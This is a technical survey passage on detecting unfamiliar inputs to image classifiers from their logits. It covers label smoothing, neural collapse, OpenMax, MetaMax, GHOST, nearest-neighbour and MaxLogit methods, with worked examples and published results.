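Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained shallow students to match a deep teacher's logits on speech and on CIFAR-10. They argued that converting logits to probabilities loses information. In one of their examples, the teacher's logits are −10, 0 and 10, which softmax turns into about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995. The gap between the first two survives softmax, but an ordinary training loss on the probabilities barely penalizes a student for failing to reproduce it. Matching logits worked better than the other objectives they tried, including squared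 error on the probabilities.

Hinton and colleagues use softmax at a high temperature, which makes the small probabilities larger. They show that matching logits is the limiting case of a very high temperature, provided each set of logits averages zero. In their example, a classifier that sees a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, yet it gives "carrot" a far smaller one.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a large network made 67 test errors on handwritten digits and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74. When every 3 was removed from the images used for distillation, the smaller network missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Raising its bias for "3" by 3.5, the value that worked best on the test set, reduced that to 14. With no 3s to train on, it must have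 learned what they look like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

Very negative logits are a less reliable part of this pattern, though, because training barely constrains them. A class with almost no probability contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and Hinton and colleagues warn that these logits could be very noisy. When they shrank the student network to 30 units per layer, moderate temperatures worked better than high ones, which suggests that the student did better when it largely ignored the lowest logits.

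### How label smoothing erases the pattern

Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the difference evenly over the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The loss is lowest when the probabilities equal these targets, which happens when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, or about 4.5. For a picture of a cat, the "cat" logit should therefore exceed the "dog" and "truck" logits by the same amount. With ordinary targets, these gaps don't have to be equal, so the wrong logits can differ widely.

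Müller and colleagues showed the effect by projecting feature vectors onto the plane through three class templates. They chose two similar ImageNet classes, toy poodle and miniature poodle, and one fish, the tench. With ordinary targets, the two poodle clusters were close together, and individual images varied in how far they lay towards the tench. With label smoothing, this variation almost disappeared.

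Label smoothing also hurt distillation. On digits, a teacher trained with dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) had a test error of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student's error rose to 0.91%. The teacher's accuracy doesn't explain the student's higher error, so the loss of similarity information is a plausible explanation.

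Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between the "airplane" and "dog" logits gives about which of 600 training images produced it. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with label smoothing. It ended slightly above the one bit needed to tell whether the image showed an airplane or a dog.

*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) and *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) both confirmed that label smoothing tightens the clusters, and found that it also moves the centres of semantically similar classes further apart. Many image classifiers have been trained with label smoothing, so the similarity pattern in their logits may be weak, which also affects how well they reject unfamiliar images.

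### Class averages and single images

Most of the measurements above compare whole classes. Mean activation vectors, confusion rates and cosine similarities between weight vectors all show that hammerheads as a group resemble great whites as a group, but a detector has to judge one image at a time.

In an example from Hinton and colleagues, one handwritten 2 may have a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 these probabilities are reversed. The logit for 3 is 6.9 higher than the logit for 7 on the first image and 6.9 lower on the second, so the average difference over the two images is zero.

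An average can even describe a pattern that no image has. Suppose half of all hammerhead photographs give logits of 6 for "hammerhead", 4 for "great white" and 0 for "whale", and the other half give 6, 0 and 4. The average is 6, 2 and 2, but the great white and whale logits are perfectly negatively correlated among hammerheads. They could still be positively correlated over a dataset that also includes baseballs, since both may be higher for any hammerhead than for a baseball. Logits that are correlated over a whole dataset therefore do not necessarily rise together within a class.

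### The objection from neural collapse

If training continues long after the classifier labels every training image correctly, the similarities may vanish. Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) summarise two of its properties in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*. First, the feature vectors of all training images in a class converge to a single point. Second, after the overall mean is subtracted, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, with a cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1) between any two, where K is the number of classes. The output weights line up with these means.

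With three classes, the weight vectors are 120 degrees apart, for instance (1, 0) for cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for dog and (−0.5, −0.87) for truck. A cat image with the feature vector (6, 0) then has logits of 6, −3 and −3, so its "dog" logit is no higher than its "truck" logit. The first property removes differences between images of the same class, and the second removes differences in how closely classes resemble each other. If both held exactly, the logits would identify the predicted class but not which other classes are similar to it.

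Yang, Steinhardt and Hu note that the usual theoretical explanation treats the features as free variables and ignores the images. Equal spacing also needs enough feature dimensions. Müller and colleagues point out that a translation model with about 30,000 output tokens and 512 features cannot achieve it, but image classifiers usually have more features than classes.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu tested whether any finer structure survives the collapse by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and training a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The features formed five clusters, as the theory predicts, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. A clustering algorithm found these smaller clusters without the original labels, and a linear classifier trained on the result reached over 93% accuracy on the original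 ten-class test set. The finer structure was still present after 1,000 epochs.

This is evidence against complete collapse within a class, but it does not show that similar classes stay close together. Another of their experiments is more relevant to that question. They split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels, which gave twenty classes in ten indistinguishable pairs. Collapse would space all twenty equally. The features first formed ten clusters, and at the end of training the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to the rest, though less so than before. This is a favourable case, because two random halves of one class are far more alike than a hammerhead and a great white.

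In another experiment, a network was trained to tell apart only the 20 families of CIFAR-100, not the classes within them. Its features for bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were separate from those for buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. However, this fine structure depends on the learning rate and weight decay, and it did not appear in VGG, an older type of network, in the experiments with merged CIFAR-10 classes.

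Ordinary training may stop short of equal spacing. In the networks of Filus and Żarski, the weights still agreed with WordNet after 400 epochs, although their average cosine similarity was near zero. That average doesn't show whether the classes are equally spaced, because it is −1/(K − 1) for any equally long weight vectors that add up to zero, whether or not similar classes are close together. A detector also receives new images, and Yang, Steinhardt and Hu cite mixed evidence on whether collapse extends to them. In one projection by Müller and colleagues, a cluster that was very tight for training images spread out towards the centre for validation images.

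AlexNet was probably far from collapse, since its accuracy was 57%. The shark pattern may therefore be weaker in modern classifiers that fit their training images perfectly.

### Orthogonal axes in logit space

*Hiding in a Plain Sight* (Komini and Girdzijauskas, 2024) reports that familiar images form clusters along the axes of logit space, with one axis per class, while unfamiliar images lie near the centre. An image on the cat axis has a high "cat" logit and values near zero for every other class, including "dog", so its logits reflect little of the similarity between cats and dogs.

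This arrangement is almost the same as neural collapse, differing only by a constant added to every logit. For example, adding 3 to the logits 6, −3 and −3 gives 9, 0 and 0, which is a point on the cat axis.

*Hiding In A Plain Sight*, an earlier anonymous version of the paper, explains the axes by the ReLU units before the output layer. Their outputs cannot be negative, so two feature vectors can be at most 90 degrees apart. The paper infers that training pushes the logits of wrong classes towards zero but not below it. However, the output weights can be negative, and so can the logits, as the "truck" logit was in the toy classifier. The paper's experiment supports the claim better than this argument does. In a ResNet-34 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, the wrong logits stayed near zero, and house numbers from SVHN produced low logits for all three classes. But three classes are too few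 to tell whether related classes respond together, and small differences between the near-zero logits could still reflect similarity.

The argument that unfamiliar images lie near the centre assumes that they are statistically independent of the familiar ones. This is reasonable when one set contains house numbers and the other contains photographs of animals, but not when a model that knows hammerheads is shown an unknown species of shark. The new shark's fins and underwater background would activate many of the same features as a hammerhead. Bendale and Boult expect such an image to produce a logit pattern close to that of a known shark but weaker overall, so they combine their comparison of patterns with a threshold on confidence.

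## Rejection by distance from a class's typical logits

OpenMax rejects inputs by comparing their logit patterns with those typical of each class. It replaces softmax in an already trained network and adds an output for "unknown".

### OpenMax step by step

The preparation uses only training images that the network classifies correctly. For each class, Bendale and Boult measure how far each of these images lies from the mean activation vector, the class's average logit vector. They fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest of these distances. The fitted curve describes how far from the average a genuine member of the class can plausibly lie. It converts any distance d into a probability that the image is an outlier:

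F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

The fit sets the shift τ, the scale λ and the shape κ separately for every class. Bendale and Boult thought the logit vectors varied too much between classes to use a single maximum distance, though that would be simpler.

For a new image, OpenMax ranks the logits and revises the top α of them. It multiplies the logit at rank i by

ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) F(d_i)

where d_i is the distance from the image to the average of the class at that rank. With α = 10, the top class can lose up to 90% of its logit, the next one up to 80%, and the tenth nothing. (The printed algorithm has only the exponential term where F should be, which would penalise nearby images most. The text and the proof both call for F.)

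The system adds the total amount it subtracted from the class logits to a new "unknown" logit, so the sum stays the same. Softmax then converts the longer list, with 1,001 entries for ImageNet, into probabilities. The system rejects the image if "unknown" has the largest probability, or if the winning class's probability is below a threshold ε.

### A worked example

In the earlier four-class example, MSP wrongly ranked a rock (0.984) as more familiar than a hammerhead shark (0.731). Suppose the class averages are as follows.

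| | Hammerhead | Great white | Cat | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hammerhead | 6 | 5 | −5 | −6 |
| Average great white | 5 | 6 | −5 | −6 |
| Average baseball | −3 | −3 | −2 | 8 |
| Shark image | 6.5 | 5.5 | −5.5 | −6.5 |
| Rock image | −1 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

Suppose every class has τ = 0, λ = 4 and κ = 4, and the system revises only the positive logits, using the factors 0.9 and 0.8 for the top two ranks. The rock's distance from the average baseball is √(2² + 2² + 0² + 4²) = √24, or about 4.9, which gives an outlier probability of 0.89. The "baseball" logit therefore loses 0.9 × 0.89, or about 81%, of its value, falling from 4 to 0.78. The other 3.22 goes to "unknown". After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 0.89 and "baseball" 0.08, so the system rejects the rock.

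The shark image is 1.0 away from the average hammerhead and 1.7 away from the average great white, with outlier probabilities of 0.004 and 0.035. The two logits fall by only 0.02 and 0.15, and "unknown" gets a probability of about 0.001. The probability of "hammerhead" rises slightly, from 0.731 to 0.755, because the "great white" logit fell more.

The example leaves out negative logits because the rule has the opposite of its intended effect on them. Multiplying a logit of −1 by 0.5 raises it to −0.5 and subtracts 0.5 from the "unknown" logit. With 1,000 classes the ten largest logits are probably positive, so this may matter little in practice. But it is a sign that the rule's output depends on any constant added to all the logits. Adding 10 to every bias would leave the softmax probabilities and all the distances unchanged, but the rock's "baseball" logit would become 14, and the rule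 would move 11.3 of it to "unknown" instead of 3.2.

### What the theorem guarantees

Bendale and Boult also prove that OpenMax limits "open space risk", the risk of giving a known label to something far from all the training data. Softmax doesn't limit this risk, because raising the largest logit always raises its probability, even if the logit vector ends up far from anything seen in training. OpenMax's outlier probability grows with distance from a class's average logits, so a threshold confines each class to a region around that average.

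The theorem applies to distances between logit vectors, not between images. An unknown object can still produce logits close to a class average, and the theorem doesn't cover how often that happens.

In both the theorem and the method, Bendale and Boult's "penultimate layer" is the one that produces the logits (FC8 in AlexNet). This is easy to mistake, because many other papers use the phrase for the layer before it, and the original paper also uses the term "feature space". *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), which Boult co-wrote, describes OpenMax as a method that uses network embeddings and distances in feature space, and its own "embedding" is the feature vector from which the network computes the logits. If OpenMax did measure distances between feature vectors, its results would not be direct evidence about logits.

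### The test on AlexNet

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 were ImageNet validation images of the 1,000 known classes. Another 15,000 came from about 360 classes that the ImageNet competition used in 2010 and had dropped by 2012. The last 15,000 were fooling images, 15 for each known class, and most of these images look meaningless to people.

With each method at its best threshold, OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It handled 9,847 more (12.3 points) than the base network, which never rejects an image. Softmax with a threshold therefore handled 6,397 more than the base network, about two thirds of OpenMax's improvement. Since AlexNet is 57% accurate on familiar images, the base network must have been right on roughly 36% of the whole test, and OpenMax on roughly 48%.

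The 4.3 points combine two quite different tasks, rejecting unknown classes and rejecting fooling images. For each task separately, Bendale and Boult report only curves of detection accuracy against the threshold. OpenMax is above softmax on both, but they describe its rejection of fooling images as "much stronger" than its rejection of unknown classes. The curves overstate OpenMax's advantage, because at any fixed threshold it tends to reject more images of every kind, including familiar ones. The overall comparison avoids this problem by using each method's best threshold, but it doesn't show how the 3,450 images divide between the two tasks. Most of them could be fooling images, which a food classifier, for example, would rarely receive.

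The number of distances used for the Weibull fit (the "tail size") has a similar trade-off. Larger tails made OpenMax better at rejecting unknown and fooling images, but with tail sizes above 20 it rejected too many familiar ones. Revising the top 10 logits worked better than revising fewer, and revising more barely helped further. Choosing these settings requires some examples of unknown classes. Bendale and Boult recommend searching for them using training images and a sample of unknown ones, although they left out fooling images when selecting the threshold.

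Using logits does not guarantee good performance. Bendale and Boult also applied an older open-set method, the 1-vs-set machine, to the logits. This method, which separates classes with linear boundaries, reached an F-measure (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.407, compared with 0.595 for OpenMax.

### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax usually fails to reject unknown classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones. One test image showed a subway train, which was not among the 1,000 known classes. Softmax labelled it a streetcar with a probability of 0.52, and OpenMax raised that to 0.64.

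This failure follows from comparing an image's logits with those typical of a class. The comparison helps OpenMax recognise a rock as a poor match for "baseball", but it also makes a subway train look like a good match for "streetcar". A confidence threshold can still reject such an image if its logits are weak, but that rejection depends on the strength of the response rather than its pattern.

OpenMax also makes mistakes on familiar images that softmax gets right. It labelled a police van an ambulance, because lowering the top class's score can leave another class with the highest score. It rejected a gyromitra (a mushroom) that softmax had correctly identified with a probability of 0.9991. It also rejected the "agama" label for a photograph of an agama (a lizard) and a jeep, but accepted each object when it was cropped out. Bendale and Boult suggest that using several averages per class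 might help, because a baseball on a desk probably activates different related classes from a baseball in a pitcher's hand.

### MetaMax drops the class averages

In *MetaMax*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) keep OpenMax's Weibull distributions and "unknown" logit but don't use averages or distances. For each class, they pool the logits of its training images, leaving out the logit for the class itself, and fit a Weibull distribution to the highest logits in the pool. They expect this fit to be more accurate than OpenMax's because each training image contributes K − 1 logits rather than a single distance.

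MetaMax keeps a new image's largest logit unchanged and scales down the next-largest ones, using the Weibull distribution fitted for each class. It adds the amount removed to "unknown", so an image is more likely to be rejected when several classes have high logits. OpenMax treats a high "great white" logit as normal for a hammerhead, but MetaMax can only count it towards "unknown".

The separate fits reduce this effect. Photographs of great whites usually produce high logits for other sharks, so the pool for "great white" contains high values and a "great white" runner-up loses little. But the pool doesn't record which classes those values came from. If the list of classes also included the lynx, the pool for "cat" would contain high values too, and a strong "cat" logit on a picture of a hammerhead would lose just as little. MetaMax accounts for whether a runner-up has close relatives, but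 not for whether it is related to the winner.

Lyu and colleagues tested it by training on six randomly chosen classes from a ten-class dataset and treating the other four as unknown. For Tiny ImageNet they trained on 20 of the 200 classes. With a DenseNet, a convolutional network, the F-measures were:

| Dataset | Softmax | OpenMax | MetaMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.644 | 0.758 | 0.813 |
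| House numbers | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.547 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.512 | 0.627 | 0.683 |

MetaMax also beat OpenMax on all four datasets with two other networks, by 0.02 to 0.07. It was much less sensitive to the tail size than OpenMax had been on AlexNet. Raising the tail size from 2 to 30 changed MetaMax's CIFAR-10 result by less than 0.001.

The softmax column is a weak baseline. In the paper's plots, softmax detects unknown classes exactly at chance level, although MSP normally does much better, probably because the softmax baseline had no rejection rule. If so, the gap between softmax and the other two columns mostly reflects the benefit of rejecting some images rather than none. The comparison between OpenMax and MetaMax is more informative, and the method that discards more of the cross-class pattern performs better.

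### GHOST compares features instead

GHOST goes back to comparing an image with what is typical for a class, but it compares feature vectors. For each class, Rabinowitz and colleagues compute the mean μ_d and standard deviation σ_d of every feature over the correctly classified training images. A new image with features h_d gets its predicted class from the largest logit, as usual. They then add up how many standard deviations each feature lies from the mean of that class,

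s = Σ_d |h_d − μ_d| / σ_d

and use z_max / s as the familiarity score. The other logits play no part in the score.

This method can separate images that MaxLogit scores equally, as the three-class toy classifier shows. Its weight vector for "cat" is (2, 1), so images with the features (2, 1) and (1, 3) both get a "cat" logit of 5, which is the largest in each case. MaxLogit therefore gives both images a score of 5. Suppose cats have average features of (2.2, 1.2), with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2. Then s is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the first image and 3 + 9 = 12 for the second, and the new scores are 3.3 and 0.4.

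GHOST does not require choosing a tail size or a distance measure. A single mislabelled training image hardly changes a mean, although it can dominate a Weibull fit. However, GHOST assumes that each feature roughly follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution within a class. A statistical test rejected this assumption for about 3% of the distributions in the two main networks and for 8% in a DenseNet.

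Rabinowitz and colleagues tested GHOST on networks trained on ImageNet. These are the AUROCs for MAE-H, a large vision transformer. The "distant" and "close" classes come from the groups that Vaze and colleagues built.

| Unfamiliar images | MSP | MaxLogit | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant ImageNet classes | 80% | 75% | 84% |
| Close ImageNet classes | 75% | 71% | 81% |
| NINCO (checked to exclude ImageNet objects) | 83% | 79% | 91% |
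| OpenImage-O (a public photograph collection) | 87% | 82% | 95% |

With ConvNeXtV2-H, a large convolutional network, GHOST beat MSP by 4 to 6 points on the same four sets. With the DenseNet, its lead mostly shrank to a few points, and MaxLogit beat it on the distant classes by 79% to 77%. With MAE-H, a feature-based nearest-neighbour method also did slightly better than GHOST on the distant classes (86%), but fell to 70% on the close ones.

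MaxLogit, which uses the raw logit alone, has a lower AUROC than the softmax probability (MSP) in every row of the table and for ConvNeXtV2-H, so the improvement must come from the comparison with typical features. The published comparisons do not include 1/s alone, so it is unclear whether the logit contributes anything.

The paper also gives OpenMax little support. It cites a large-scale evaluation in which OpenMax trailed some simple baselines.

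### Nearest neighbours in logit space

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, measure the Euclidean distance from a new image's whole logit vector to that of its k-th nearest training image, rather than to a class average. A large distance marks the image as unfamiliar. They use k = 5 for handwritten digits and k = 10 for CIFAR-10.

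A nearest-neighbour search avoids a weakness of averages. Suppose again that half of all hammerhead photographs give logits of (6, 4, 0) for "hammerhead", "great white" and "whale", and the other half give (6, 0, 4). OpenMax would compare new images with the average, (6, 2, 2), which is 2.8 away from every real hammerhead. A nearest-neighbour search would match a real hammerhead to a training image at distance zero, while an image with logits of (6, 2, 2) would be 2.8 away from its closest match.

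Raina and Schmah illustrate the value of the other logits with a picture of clothing that a digit classifier labelled "2". The picture's "2" logit was fairly typical for a 2, but its "0" and "8" logits were not. We would expect such cases if the argument for cross-class patterns is right, but this is only one chosen image.

They also tried a variant, kNN+, which adds the distance to the closest class and subtracts the average distance to the other classes. This variant penalises images that are about equally far from every class. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images. Softmax entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The Bayesian rows are for a method that averages the outputs of 500 networks, with weights drawn from a learned distribution.

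| Training images | Softmax entropy | MaxLogit | kNN | kNN+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 digits | 73.3% | 50.4% | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| 1,000 digits, Bayesian | 91.8% | 93.5% | 86.5% | 93.8% |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 90.7% | 81.8% | 90.3% |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10, Bayesian | 91.2% | 92.6% | 81.3% | 90.9% |

In the first row, using the whole vector instead of the largest logit raises AUROC by 35 points. Part of this gain comes from detecting unusually large logits rather than from class similarity. On Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 alphabets, MaxLogit scored only 28% because the unfamiliar characters usually produced larger top logits than the digits did. Under MaxLogit, a larger value counts as more familiar, whereas a distance can flag logits that are too large as well as too small, and kNN scored almost 100%. The gap is still wide without Omniglot, with averages of about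 58% for MaxLogit and 81% for kNN.

kNN's advantage disappears in the other rows. On the CIFAR-10 network, which had been pre-trained on ImageNet, kNN did worse than MaxLogit on all four unfamiliar sets. Averaging over many digit networks raised MaxLogit from 50.4% to 93.5%, well above kNN. Using the whole logit vector seems to have helped most where the largest logit was unreliable, in a network trained from scratch on very few images.

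### Can these results isolate the cross-class pattern?

OpenMax and the nearest-neighbour search are the two methods here that respond to which other classes have high logits. Both use a distance that also depends on the size of the logits. For two logit vectors a and b that each add up to zero, the squared distance splits into two parts:

‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between them. The first part compares their lengths and the second their directions. For the rock and the average baseball, the squared distance of 24 consists of 21 from length and 3 from direction. The rock's logits have nearly the right pattern for a baseball, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, but they are only half as large. With the direction part alone, its distance would be 1.7 and its outlier probability 0.035, and OpenMax would have accepted it. A correct rejection by OpenMax is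 therefore not evidence that the pattern was wrong.

One way to separate the two would be to shuffle the losing logits within every training and test image, refit the detector and test it again. MSP, MaxLogit and the energy score would not change, because none of them depends on which class each losing logit belongs to. Any drop in accuracy for OpenMax or kNN would measure how much they gain from information about which classes respond together. None of the four papers reports such a test.

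Bendale and Boult compared several distance measures. Their main test used a mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance, but cosine distance alone, which ignores the length of the logit vector, performed only marginally worse. This suggests that much of the useful information in AlexNet's distances came from the vector's direction. However, direction also reflects how far the winning logit stands out from the rest, which MSP already measures. The later steps of OpenMax also still use the raw size of the logits.

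## Rejection by the largest logit

MaxLogit uses only the largest logit, unlike OpenMax and the nearest-neighbour search. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it in 2019 because they expected MSP to work badly for classifiers with many similar classes.

### How look-alikes lower the largest probability

ImageNet's classes include the Siberian husky and the malamute, two sled dogs that both classifiers and people confuse. Suppose a photograph of a husky gives "husky" a logit of 15 and each of the other 999 classes a logit of 0. MSP is then 0.9997. If "malamute" also gets a logit of 15, MSP falls to 0.50, although the photograph is no less familiar. MaxLogit stays at 15. The shark in the earlier shark-and-rock example got a low MSP for the same reason.

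Hendrycks and colleagues add that logits, being unnormalised, are not affected by the number of classes. This is true of the calculation, but a network trained with an extra class may learn different logits for the old ones. If the logits add up to zero, MaxLogit equals the largest logit minus the average, so a high logit for another class still lowers it slightly. Suppose the largest logit is 15 above all the others, and one of them then rises to match it. MaxLogit falls by 0.015 with 1,000 classes and by 1.5 with ten, while MSP roughly halves in both cases. MaxLogit's lower sensitivity to similar classes should therefore matter most when there are many classes.

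A high logit for a second class doesn't lower the MaxLogit score, whether or not the two classes are similar. If the second logit of 15 belonged to "teapot" instead of "malamute", the score would be the same, even though few images of huskies resemble teapots.

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of the paper's authors, attributes the problem to softmax. Softmax keeps the order of the classes within an image but can change the order of the images, because it turns absolute differences into relative ones. However, softmax preserves every difference between an image's logits, so the reordering could also come from keeping only the largest probability.

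### Results on ImageNet and Places365

Hendrycks and colleagues tested both scores on two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Some of the unfamiliar images were synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (each pixel value is randomly −1 or 1) and computer-generated blobs. The others were photographs of textures and scenes, including Places69, whose scene categories do not occur in Places365. The table gives the AUROCs for both scores, with those for a third method, KL matching, in the last column.

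| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | MSP | MaxLogit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| ImageNet | Rademacher noise | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| ImageNet | Blobs | 80% | 79% | 99% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 80% | 87% | 85% |
| ImageNet | LSUN scenes | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Places365 scenes | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Places365 | Gaussian noise | 93% | 96% | 93% |
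| Places365 | Rademacher noise | 89% | 93% | 100% |
| Places365 | Blobs | 72% | 98% | 93% |
| Places365 | Textures | 65% | 79% | 79% |
| Places365 | Places69 scenes | 61% | 64% | 65% |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main table leaves out the blobs and gives MaxLogit 79% on Rademacher noise for ImageNet, which is its result for blobs.)

The paper reports that replacing MSP with MaxLogit raised the average AUROC from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365. However, the individual MSP results listed for ImageNet average 83.8%, not 85.2%, so the gain there may be closer to 3.5 points than 2. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the average false-alarm rate on familiar images fell from 41.3% to 35.8% on ImageNet and from 53.0% to 36.6% on Places365.

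Synthetic images account for much of the improvement on Places365. The five gains in AUROC add up to 50 points, of which the blobs contribute 26 and the two kinds of noise 7. On the two photographic sets alone, the average rises from 63.0% to 71.5%, a gain of 8.5 points that comes mostly from textures. Both detectors do much worse on these two sets than on all five together. MaxLogit gains only 3 points on Places69, where the unfamiliar images are also photographs of scenes. For ImageNet, leaving out the synthetic images slightly increases MaxLogit's advantage, with the average on the three photographic sets rising from 78.0% to 82.3%.

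On CIFAR-10, MaxLogit barely improved on MSP, with an average AUROC of 90.22% against 90.08%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10's classes are relatively distinct, so earlier work on small datasets could easily have missed the benefit. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate class similarity, because the datasets also differ in image size and the CIFAR-10 test followed an earlier paper's set-up. The number of classes alone can't explain the results, since Places365 has fewer classes than ImageNet but shows a much larger gain, which may be because scene categories overlap more than object categories do. Training one network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and another on its 20 superclasses would be more informative, because the images would be the same and only the number of similar classes would change.

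The version that Hendrycks and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022 tests ImageNet classifiers on Species, a new dataset of over 700,000 images covering more than a thousand unfamiliar species. The paper still reports that MaxLogit beats earlier methods on large classification problems, photographs with several labels, and street scenes.

### KL matching uses only softmax probabilities

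Hendrycks and colleagues also describe KL matching in the 2019 version. They developed it to check the intuition behind MaxLogit. It uses only softmax probabilities, so it can serve as a control for the claim that softmax destroys the useful information.

The method first runs the classifier on a validation set of familiar images and groups them by predicted class. The average probability vector of each group becomes the template d_k for class k. This requires no labels. For a new image with probabilities p, the method computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from each template,

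KL(p ‖ d_k) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / d_k,i)

and uses the smallest value as the score. The divergence is zero when the two vectors are identical, and it becomes large when the image has substantial probability on a class that is rare in the template.

Suppose a classifier has only four classes, and the template for "husky" is the closest one for both images below.

| | Husky | Malamute | Wolf | Teapot | Divergence |
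|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky template | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.01 | |
| First image | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Second image | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.33 |

Both images have an MSP of 0.55. If the classifier's logits add up to zero, the images also have the same MaxLogit, because the second row contains the same probabilities as the first in a different order. KL matching separates them easily, since the classifier often assigns some probability to "malamute" when it sees a husky, but hardly ever to "teapot".

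KL matching reached an average AUROC of 88.7% on ImageNet, slightly above MaxLogit's 87.2%, and equaled MaxLogit's 85.8% on Places365. On the photographic sets alone, it averaged 81.0% on ImageNet and 72.0% on Places365, again close to MaxLogit. The softmax probabilities therefore contained enough information for a detector about as good as MaxLogit, which suggests that MSP loses the useful information by discarding all but the largest one. Begon and Geurts's high-temperature score also supports this, since it recovered nearly all of the raw logit's advantage from softmax outputs.

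The result for Places365 is less certain than the one for ImageNet. In the dissertation, Basart reports that KL matching scored 87.3% on ImageNet, the same as MaxLogit, but only 80.0% on Places365, where MSP scored 75.7% and MaxLogit 85.9%. By those figures, KL matching achieved less than half of MaxLogit's gain over MSP on Places365.

Two methods can also have equal averages while using different information. On the ImageNet network, KL matching detects blobs far better (99% against 79%) but Rademacher noise less well. Its templates record how confident the classifier usually is for each class and which other classes usually share the probability, and KL matching could benefit from either.

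Hendrycks and colleagues preferred MaxLogit because it performs about as well and doesn't need the extra data.

### Photographs with several labels

A photograph can show a person, a bicycle and a dog at once. Classifiers for such images usually treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and convert its logit z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). These probabilities need not add up to 1, so MSP has no natural counterpart here.

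Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks of this kind on two photograph collections, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, and tested them on 20 unfamiliar classes, including dolphins, octopuses and croissants. MaxLogit reached AUROCs of 90.9% and 90.3%. Using the largest softmax probability instead lowered AUROC by 19.6% on MS-COCO. Under softmax, the person, the bicycle and the dog would reduce each other's probabilities, just as the husky and the malamute did, although the three look nothing alike.

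This result shows that softmax hurts detection by normalizing scores across classes. It doesn't show that logits are better than probabilities in general, because a sigmoid probability always increases with its logit. The largest sigmoid probability therefore ranks images exactly as MaxLogit does, apart from rounding.

The average logit performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 47.9% and 55.5%. The common offset could have carried information, because a sigmoid classifier's training loss depends on the absolute level of each logit. However, most of the known objects are missing from any given photograph, so a network that assigns a high logit to "dog" may also assign very low logits to "sheep" and "aeroplane", which pulls the average down.

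Basart tested a typicality score that adapts the idea of KL matching to images with several labels. For each class, it averages the full set of class probabilities over validation images in which that class has a probability above 50%. It then compares a new image's probabilities with the average for every class the image appears to contain, and adds up the distances. The score therefore uses information about which objects usually appear together. Its AUROCs, 88.1% on PASCAL VOC and 88.7% on MS-COCO, were slightly below MaxLogit's, but its FPR95 on PASCAL VOC was better, at 28.1% against MaxLogit's 35.6%.

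### Unfamiliar objects in street scenes

A segmentation network gives every pixel its own logits and label, such as "road" or "building", so a detector can mark the unfamiliar part of a picture rather than reject all of it. Hendrycks and colleagues built two tests for this. StreetHazards places 250 kinds of foreign object, from kangaroos to bathtubs, in simulated driving scenes. BDD-Anomaly uses real street photographs and leaves motorcycles, bicycles and trains out of the training data.

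With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar pixels, MSP wrongly flagged 33.7% of familiar pixels on StreetHazards, while MaxLogit flagged 26.5%. On BDD-Anomaly, MaxLogit reduced the rate from 24.5% to 14.0%. It also raised AUROC from 87.7% to 89.3% on StreetHazards and from 87.7% to 92.6% on BDD-Anomaly. Even with MaxLogit, most flagged pixels on BDD-Anomaly would be false alarms, because unfamiliar objects fill only 0.83% of the average image.

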